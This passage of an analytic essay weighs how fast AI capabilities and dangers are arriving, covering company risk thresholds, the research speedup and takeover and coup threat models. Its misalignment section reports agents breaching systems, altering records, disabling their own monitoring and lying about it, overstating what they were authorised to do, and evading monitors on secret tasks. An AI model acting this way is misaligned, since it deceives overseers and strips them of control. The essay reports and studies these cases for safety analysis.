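A longer wait before the public gets similar models would help defenders only if they used the time. AISI treats the lag as a chance for defenders with the best closed models to strengthen computer systems before attackers get similar tools. But in an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who fix flaws faster may therefore reveal more of them to attackers, unless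 they can get the fixes to users just as quickly.

### What evidence would settle the order

To compare coups with AI takeovers, researchers could have the same AI system try to seize power in a simulation, first alone and then with the help of a cooperative president or general. If a much weaker system could succeed with human help, a coup would require much less capable AI than a takeover. Repeating the test on successive models would show roughly how many years of progress separate the two capability levels. A simulation might still miss how real soldiers and judges would respond.

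Researchers would also need to know whether AI systems keep obeying as they become more capable. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report incidents involving internal AI, how they oversee these systems, and how they decide to use them more widely. People plotting a coup would have less time to use AI safely if disobedience became more common or harder to detect as capability rose. If systems stayed obedient on long and important tasks, the case that coups come first would be stronger.

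For misuse, the most useful measure would be how far open-weight models trail the best internal systems while research is speeding up. Current estimates mostly compare public releases. Independent testers could run the same tests on open models and unreleased ones if companies gave them access. If the lag shrank in proportion to the speedup, that would support the usual order. If it stayed the same in calendar months, dangers from inside AI companies would move ahead of new kinds of widespread misuse.

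Governments could track how many military and administrative jobs AI had taken over, and how many people could still refuse an order. Procurement records would reveal much of this if a leader openly replaced his staff, but not a secret loyalty or a company's private use of a powerful model. A software-driven takeoff shortens those two routes most. Detecting them would require inspectors who could examine the company's models, training records and internal use.

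## How far apart the dangers have arrived since 2025

The worked examples so far assumed the gaps between dangers. Since 2025, documents from AI companies have provided dated evidence of how far apart some dangers actually arrived. A company that releases a powerful model usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it chose. Some companies also publish risk reports and accounts of incidents. The dates in these documents show when a company began to treat a danger as real, which may be well before or after a catastrophe became feasible.

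### Biological weapons

Anthropic acted first, announcing stricter protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). They were aimed at people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some block dangerous requests, while more than 100 security controls make the model harder to steal. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying a large model would take a long time. Anthropic had ruled out the need for such protections with its previous model. It had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them, but wanted to test and refine them before they became necessary.

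Eight weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) placed it in OpenAI's "High" category for biology and chemistry, which is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It was the first OpenAI product in that category, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI also called the classification a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the product could give such help.

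Better evidence about the models of that period came in February 2026, when Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. If it had two equal groups and 10 percent of the people without AI succeeded, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 28 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even so, the result suggests that the companies added their safeguards before AI gave novices a large practical advantage.

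Models have improved since then, at least on written tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a score of 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, where experts averaged 0.22. A novice with such a model may still lack the manual skill to do the work, and a written test can't show how much that matters. The trial's result is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

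Anthropic distinguishes two thresholds for biological risk. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. The company has conservatively treated several models as having crossed it. A model crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

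Mythos 5.1 fell short too. Biology experts who tested it gave it a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4, indicating that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. It rarely produced new ideas, and it made mistakes that only knowledgeable users caught. In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable public model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model to write research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for plans written with an earlier Claude model, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

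Anthropic judged that its models had not yet crossed the higher threshold nearly 18 months after it began guarding against the lower one. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, shows that the company changed its definition of the higher threshold during that time. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but asks what result would have changed it. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the evidence on Mythos 5.1, wants outside organisations to help develop new tests and independent assessments of the risk. Until companies fix the definition and the passing mark in advance, when a model crosses this threshold will depend partly on their discretion.

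### Computer attacks

The first serious cyber thresholds came in early 2026. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a launch as "High" in cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) again describes this as a precaution, taken because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic had stronger evidence two months later. In its tests, Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The model's *System Card* (2026) says Anthropic decided against a general release largely because of these abilities. The company instead offered the model for defensive work to a limited set of partners, about 40 organisations according to the Data Protection Report (2026). Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require this restriction,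 so the date marks a company decision about a demonstrated ability rather than the crossing of an official threshold.

The Data Protection Report notes that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities were a by-product of general improvements in reasoning, programming and working independently, and that other leading companies are pursuing the same improvements. This partly supports the simplification of putting different dangers on one scale of ability, because the same progress that makes AI a better programmer also makes it a more dangerous hacker. The simplification works less well for biology, where somebody has to put AI's help into practice in a laboratory.

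Anthropic also has two tiers for cyber risk. In the lower tier, a model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but needs people to complete a large operation. In the higher tier, it can run an operation by itself, invent new methods and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but described it as "getting closer" to the higher one.

It kept Mythos 5.2 below the higher tier in November, although the model was considerably better at finding flaws. In a test on 1,829 already published flaws, it rediscovered 89.6 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as saying that the model roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding flaws there.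 These tests measure only part of what the higher tier requires, because a model can be excellent at finding flaws and still need people to choose targets and recover when an attack fails.

The companies kept guarding against biological misuse when they added safeguards against cyber misuse, as we would expect if old dangers remain when new ones arrive. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was treating new models for ordinary ChatGPT users as "High" in both fields.

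### AI systems acting outside their instructions

No company published a comparable date for misalignment. The clearest evidence is a series of incidents in 2026, most of them involving OpenAI's agents.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI made public in July, was more worrying for what it showed about agents' behaviour, because many had worked together outside their task and tried to alter the records. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their developer's computers and form networks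 that people would struggle to contain.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Days later it described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work, and one then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence with a task but had no satisfying explanation. Neither case was a catastrophe, but systems that weaken their monitors make later failures harder to catch.

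Anthropic found milder problems in its own use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs the company monitored, the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised. Anthropic believed the model was trying to finish its task in each case and found no sign of long-term deception.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incident disclosures, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Its threat model for misaligned systems already applied to Mythos 5.1 and some earlier models. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue a goal while hiding it. Such a system could make a later catastrophe more likely, which requires much less capability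 than taking over alone.

By one measure, misbehaviour fell sharply while ability rose. Anthropic gave several models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most tasks could not be completed without leaving it. Mythos 5, from June, used forbidden material in 39 percent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. If Barak's measure of misalignment followed the same trend, it would be shrinking quickly. But the 5.2 models also voiced more suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model, so they might have behaved well because they had learned to recognise the test. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes their behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

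Models have also become better at hiding misbehaviour. In one set of tests, models try to complete a secret task while another AI monitors them. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9 or 22 percent of the time, depending on the setting. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15 percent of the time against an older, weaker monitor. Anthropic had improved its monitor roughly as fast as the models improved at evading it, so the risk changed little. It would be hard to keep the risk steady if models improved faster than Anthropic could build and check new monitors.

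### Power concentration has no threshold

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published risk categories include a level of AI ability at which a small group could seize power. On Windows on Theory, Barak observes that many company policies consider catastrophic cyberattacks and weapons. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, does address power grabs, but it sets a rule for the model rather than a level of ability to watch for.

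Two of Anthropic's existing categories come close. One covers AI that could dramatically accelerate research in fields such as weapons, robotics and AI itself, which concerns the company partly because it could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. After releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in this category for AI research, based on what it expected from future models. The other covers harmful manipulation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the higher tier in a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the campaign's targets were simulated people and the test had become too easy to show differences between models.

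Without a threshold, the nearest measurable sign is how far the public's access to AI lags behind that of people inside AI companies. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company first released a model of that class to everyone on 9 June, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced. For about three and a half months, a few organisations had a kind of AI that nobody else could use. The August risk report also covered two internal models that Anthropic had no plans to release, and in November the company had an internal model somewhat stronger than Mythos 5.2.

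Access to the released models has meanwhile widened. In June, only a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, through a programme Anthropic ran with the US government. By November, organisations working on security or biomedical research could apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone else could use the same underlying model with strong safeguards in those two fields. These limits resemble the narrow restrictions Barak prefers, because they keep dangerous help from most people while still letting them use the model to write, plan or analyse a government's budget.

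A private lead of a few months does not show that a company's leaders could carry out a coup, which would also depend on what the internal model could do and whether anyone else could resist it. Barak thinks legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, a gap that would matter more than public access if a president misused AI. No one has published a measure of this gap comparable to the company thresholds.

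### Dates and intervals

The table shows the time elapsed since Anthropic first used its stricter weapons safeguards. It lists the first cyber thresholds, the incidents and the later risk assessments as separate kinds of evidence.

| Date | Event | Danger | Months since the first event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic applies stricter weapons safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Misuse (mainly biological) | 0 |
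| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI first treats a product as "High" in biology | Misuse (biological) | 2 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI first treats a model as "High" in cybersecurity | Misuse (cyber) | 8.5 |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release | Misuse (cyber) | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | Misalignment | About 13 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI reports the Hugging Face break-in | Misalignment | About 14 |
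| August 2026 | Anthropic raises its misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" | Misalignment | About 15 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2, judging it below the higher biological and cyber thresholds | Misuse | 17.5 |
| No date | No company threshold | Power concentration | – |

The first biological precaution came eight and a half months before the first cyber one, and the Medicare breach came four or five months after the cyber precaution. A government that started preparing a law when Opus 4 came out, and needed two years to finish it, would still be working on it in December 2026. If these dates marked the real danger thresholds, the stages would already be too close together for defences that take years to prepare, even without an intelligence explosion.

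Companies chose the first biological and cyber dates out of caution, so the dates do not mark the real thresholds. The companies may also have been more cautious in one field than in the other. Suppose Anthropic added its weapons safeguards 12 months before AI became dangerous in biology, while OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" only two months before AI became dangerous in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity would then have crossed its real threshold in month 10.5 and biology in month 12, which reverses the order in the table.

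There is some reason to suspect a difference of this kind. Mythos Preview found real flaws in widely used software within a year of the first weapons safeguards, whereas the novice trial found no significant benefit in the laboratory. But companies could also have been late. OpenAI warned in its ChatGPT agent document that tests show only the minimum a model can do, since better instructions or further training may bring out more.

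The misalignment dates in the table mark incidents rather than danger thresholds. An incident shows that an AI system behaved badly in a particular situation, but not that it could cause a catastrophe. The incidents therefore support the claim that people began to see serious misaligned behaviour while they were still building defences against misuse, but not that AI takeover became feasible a year after AI-assisted bioweapons.

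Disclosure affects the dates too. Australia learned of the Medicare breach about three months late, and outsiders cannot date an incident that a company has not noticed or reported. The concentration of OpenAI's cases in May and June could reflect a real change in its models, heavier use of agents, or a more thorough search of the records from those months.

### Why one history cannot reveal the speed

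Even perfect dates would not be enough to tell what kind of takeoff is under way, because they give only the spacing in the formula spacing = G/s. In 8.5 months, AI could make 8.5 months' worth of progress at the reference pace, or 17 months' worth at twice that pace. The shorter gap between the cyber threshold and the Medicare breach might mean that AI progress had sped up, or equally that this kind of misbehaviour needed little more ability than the hacking did.

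Researchers can try to measure the pace separately. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy research group IAPS, cites a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, down from every eight. That would be a pace multiplier of 2 in cybersecurity. But the doubling time for hacking may not apply to biology or politics, and a jump by one unusually strong model can look like a lasting acceleration.

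Anthropic has changed its mind about whether its models are improving at a faster rate, which it measures with an index that combines many tests of ability. In September, the company thought Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that didn't change how fast its models improved afterwards. By November, it considered a lasting increase in the rate of improvement the better explanation. The index is imprecise over short periods. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and its predecessor Opus 5 scored 160.7, but the 95 percent range for Mythos 5.1 alone was almost 11 points wide. Mowshowitz believes the true error is usually much smaller.

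The early part of a fast takeoff would be particularly hard to recognise. Suppose the next threshold is two years of progress away at today's pace. AI would reach it in 24 months if the pace stayed constant, but in about 11.5 months if the pace doubled every six months. After the first three months, the accelerating case would have produced 3.6 months of progress, compared with 3 in the constant case. Today's tests could easily miss that difference. By the time the acceleration was obvious, much of the time to prepare would be gone.

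### What would distinguish a gradual takeoff from a fast one

The most useful future evidence will be the dates when models cross the higher thresholds that companies have already defined. In a gradual takeoff, AI that can run cyber operations alone and AI that can replace rare weapons experts would probably arrive well apart, with time to study each. If both arrived within a few months, together with a sharp rise in models' ability to evade monitoring, that would be strong evidence of a software-driven takeoff. A fast takeoff could also first widen the gap between fields, if cyber abilities advanced quickly while the need for experiments slowed progress in biology. Both comparisons require companies to keep their definitions fixed, because lowering one threshold and raising another could create or hide a cluster of dangers without any change in the technology.

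Repeating the novice trial with each new generation of models would help fill the largest gap in the biological evidence. If researchers used the same harmless tasks and similar participants each time, they could see when AI began to make a substantial difference in the laboratory. If scores improved on written tests but not in the trial, that would suggest that the need for physical skill was still separating biological misuse from the digital dangers. In a fast takeoff, the trials would have to be quick, or companies would replace the models before the results were ready.

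For misalignment, the rate of incidents per amount of use and the agents' aims matter more than the total number of incidents. A company that runs ten times as many agents will probably see more failures even if its models have become safer. So far, Anthropic's cases seem to involve models trying too hard to finish their tasks. Agents that pursued unrelated goals, or kept themselves running after their developer tried to stop them, would be a much more serious sign. If this behaviour appeared only one model generation after the milder kind, people would have had little time to learn from the warnings.

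Companies could also report how long their staff use each model before the public gets it, how much more capable it is than the best public model, and whether legislators, courts and independent inspectors have access. The length of the private lead alone would be misleading, because a shorter lead could contain more progress if AI were improving faster.

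## Whether AI research is accelerating enough to close the gaps

Researchers cannot tell how fast AI is improving from the dates on which dangers appeared, so they have tried to measure the pace of AI research itself. Some use past progress to estimate how fast research would go if AI did all of it, while others look for a speedup that has already begun. They got much more evidence in November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data and OpenAI released a record of its models' progress since GPT-3.5.

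### Returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, r, describe how much AI software improves as researchers do more work on it. If r is 2, doubling the total research ever done makes the software four times as efficient, which is two doublings. If r is 0.5, the total has to double twice before efficiency doubles once.

When AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The next doubling takes more work than the last, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. In a simple model that ignores duplicated work, each doubling takes

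2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1, the extra work and the extra researchers cancel out. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes four months, which is an invented figure.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Never |
| 1 | The same | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 33 months |
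| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 13 months |

The main estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years after full automation. At that pace, a year of today's progress would take five weeks.

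Progress speeds up much less at the low end of that range than at the high end. At r = 1.2, the pace reaches ten times its starting value only after efficiency has doubled 20 times, a millionfold gain, compared with seven doublings at r = 1.9. If software gains ran out after a thousandfold improvement, as in Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, progress at r = 1.2 would peak at about three times its starting pace.

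An r above 1 is also unusual. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth model for technology as a whole, r is λ divided by β, and their values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β give an r of about 0.3, so the feedback would fade quickly. The case for a software-driven takeoff therefore requires ideas in AI to get harder to find far more slowly than ideas elsewhere. This must also remain true after AI has taken over the research, but the historical data come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

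The estimates could also be too low. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that models of this kind describe an explosion in AI's efficiency or in the amount of AI labour, rather than in AI's intelligence. AIs doing research could also make their successors smarter, and presumably would whenever that was the better use of their time.

### Experiments, stubborn tasks and training runs

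Millions of AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose a useful test takes 1 percent of the computing power of a full training run, and a company has enough chips to run 100 tests at once. If its training runs grow tenfold and the tests have to grow with them, the same chips can run only ten tests at once, however many AI researchers the company has. If tests of the original size still predict what works at full scale, the company can keep running 100.

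Researchers don't know which of these is closer to the truth. According to Chan and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu's limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Low-compute experiments may reveal little about much larger scales. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways of doing so.

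Work that AI cannot do also limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose a project takes people 100 days. If AI does 90 percent of the work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 10 days. To speed research up further, AI would have to take over some of the remaining tasks, which are probably the hardest for it to do.

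Theoretical work cited by Chan and colleagues suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this, but nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation. AI's share of AI research is at least rising quickly. Anthropic reported that AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August.

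Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a company cannot use the model for research until training ends. In the meantime, it can keep improving an existing model, or it can find methods that reach a given level of capability with less training. Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace, although AI can make its own training data in fields such as mathematics and programming, where it can check its answers.

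### Growth without a singularity

If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes four months, later doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite, but the standard equations produce a singularity whenever growth is faster than exponential.

Ord shows that the conclusion depends on the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, which the equations leave out. A singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build. The first generation is twice as efficient as its predecessor, the next is four times as efficient, then 16 times, then 256 times. After a year, efficiency has risen about 33,000-fold. This growth is extraordinary,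 but efficiency will still be finite after every later year.

In a middle case, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for example because they learned a little from one another. Ord thinks this case arises only under fairly narrow conditions in the standard equations, but is considerably more likely once generation time is taken into account. A period of explosive growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the loop.

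A long generation time makes a literal singularity less likely and gives people a few months between models, but it can also put several dangers into the same model. In the example, the last three months of the year bring a 256-fold gain in one step. If the abilities needed for a bioweapon, a coup and a takeover all lie within that step, one new model crosses all three thresholds on the day it is finished. Ord warns that bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power.

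### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up research now comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, it could see test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, lines of code, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

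METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures model ability. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

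The unreleased models affect this estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, did not include data from the newer unreleased models. According to 80,000 Hours, METR also tried other statistical methods, other sets of tests and leaving out particular models, and nearly every version gave a speedup of about two.

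METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at only 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. The timing also fits, since the speedup began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher said people had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

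Most of AI's contribution seems to come from assisting people. If AI had done 26 percent of the research instantly and made no difference to the rest, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's staff also told METR that assistance mattered more than fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

Staff gave far higher estimates of their own gains in informal polls, where people using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who finishes a task in an hour may still have to wait a week for an experiment.

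METR also looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found none likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the compute bottleneck, since METR saw the relevant figures. However, METR was not confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times during the study.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says in the summary of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speedup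 would help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

### Other explanations for the doubling

Critics have focused on the index because it is the part they can see. Ord objects that the Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. Both readings still include some acceleration. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the index was the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic did not redact, but was not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

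A more awkward objection, from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, perhaps just because Anthropic was late to benefit from the same kind of training.

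Earlier work supports the first half of this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's speedup looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier models, and that Anthropic may have been catching up.

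This matters because the dangers depend on the best AI anywhere. If Anthropic only caught up with a pace OpenAI had already reached, the best AI may be improving little faster than in 2025, even though Anthropic is moving twice as fast. A government that used Anthropic's multiplier would then expect the next danger too early. Both explanations can also be true, since better reasoning models are better research assistants. AI probably now makes a real contribution to Anthropic's progress, but the size of that contribution is much less certain.

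### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic had already set its threshold for concern at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company planned to have much stronger protection against theft and to be monitoring everything that happened in its AI development.

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR analysed the company's private numbers and got a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since accepted that it met the threshold. 80,000 Hours notes that the company had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

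The estimate's range, 1.5 to 2.8, is far wider than the difference between 1.97 and 2. A company that waits for such a measure to clearly exceed 2 could still be waiting when the true figure is nearer 3. Anthropic needed about three months and an outside review to go from denying that it had reached the threshold to accepting that it had.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its "loss" measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. Perplexity converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens the model is, in effect, choosing among. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1.

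These small differences in loss accompany large changes in ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could reason productively in steps, and that powerful new abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared below 0.8. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

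In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. If one dangerous ability appeared at a loss of 0.76 and another at 0.70, the time to build a defence between them would shrink accordingly.

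Loss is falling seven times as fast as before, but AI is not necessarily improving seven times as fast. Loss measures only pretraining, the first phase of building a model, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that later teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more useful. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining, so the earlier rate at which loss fell is an unusually low baseline.

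The recent drop may also be the delayed result of older work. Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. That would produce a steep fall without help from AI. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and credits automation only in part. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that its test set is small.

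Pachocki nonetheless thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He points to mathematics, where OpenAI had tried its models on open problems for more than a year before an upgrade produced a rush of major results. Machine learning may contain similar simple ideas that people have overlooked. But checking a proof takes far less computing power than checking whether an idea improves a large model, so the comparison depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large models.

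Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a shared limit, partly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He also reports that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in ability than larger training runs, as a software-driven takeoff would require. He still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

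### Benchmarks and real work

Companies can also measure how much real research AI completes. According to OpenAI's figures, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its AI could complete rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. If a project consists of five such tasks and a failure in any of them ruins it, AI would complete about 2 percent of projects by itself in October, up from less than 0.1 percent in March. The share of whole projects that AI can complete can therefore grow very fast while AI still fails at most of them.

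In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do. Many of these forecasts extrapolate METR's measurements of the longest task an AI can complete, with length counted as the time a skilled person would need. METR's tests have to be easy to grade automatically, which favours tidy tasks over the messy ones that fill most working days. Naam finds that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in actual research.

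METR has found the same problem in its own work. In March 2026, its *Notes* reported that maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed a well-known automated test.

This criticism alone is compatible with a doubled pace. If AI could always handle real tasks only a tenth as long as the test tasks, the tests would overstate its ability but still measure its rate of improvement correctly. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's tests would predict. If that continues, research will accelerate less than the tests suggest.

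Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam's analysis uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparable figures. METR's interviews and internal records partly address the criticism because they cover more than tests, but most of that material is secret. Tests can also understate progress. METR notes that scores on mathematics tests have not begun to rise much faster, although AI has started to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

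### Forecasts of the takeoff

Before these measurements appeared, the AI Futures Project had shifted its forecasts towards a slower takeoff. The forecast behind AI 2027 had a median of about one year from the first superhuman coder to superintelligence, whereas Lifland's later forecast gives a 40 percent chance that this will take more than three years. Three years would be long enough to complete many of the defences that could not be finished in a one-year takeoff.

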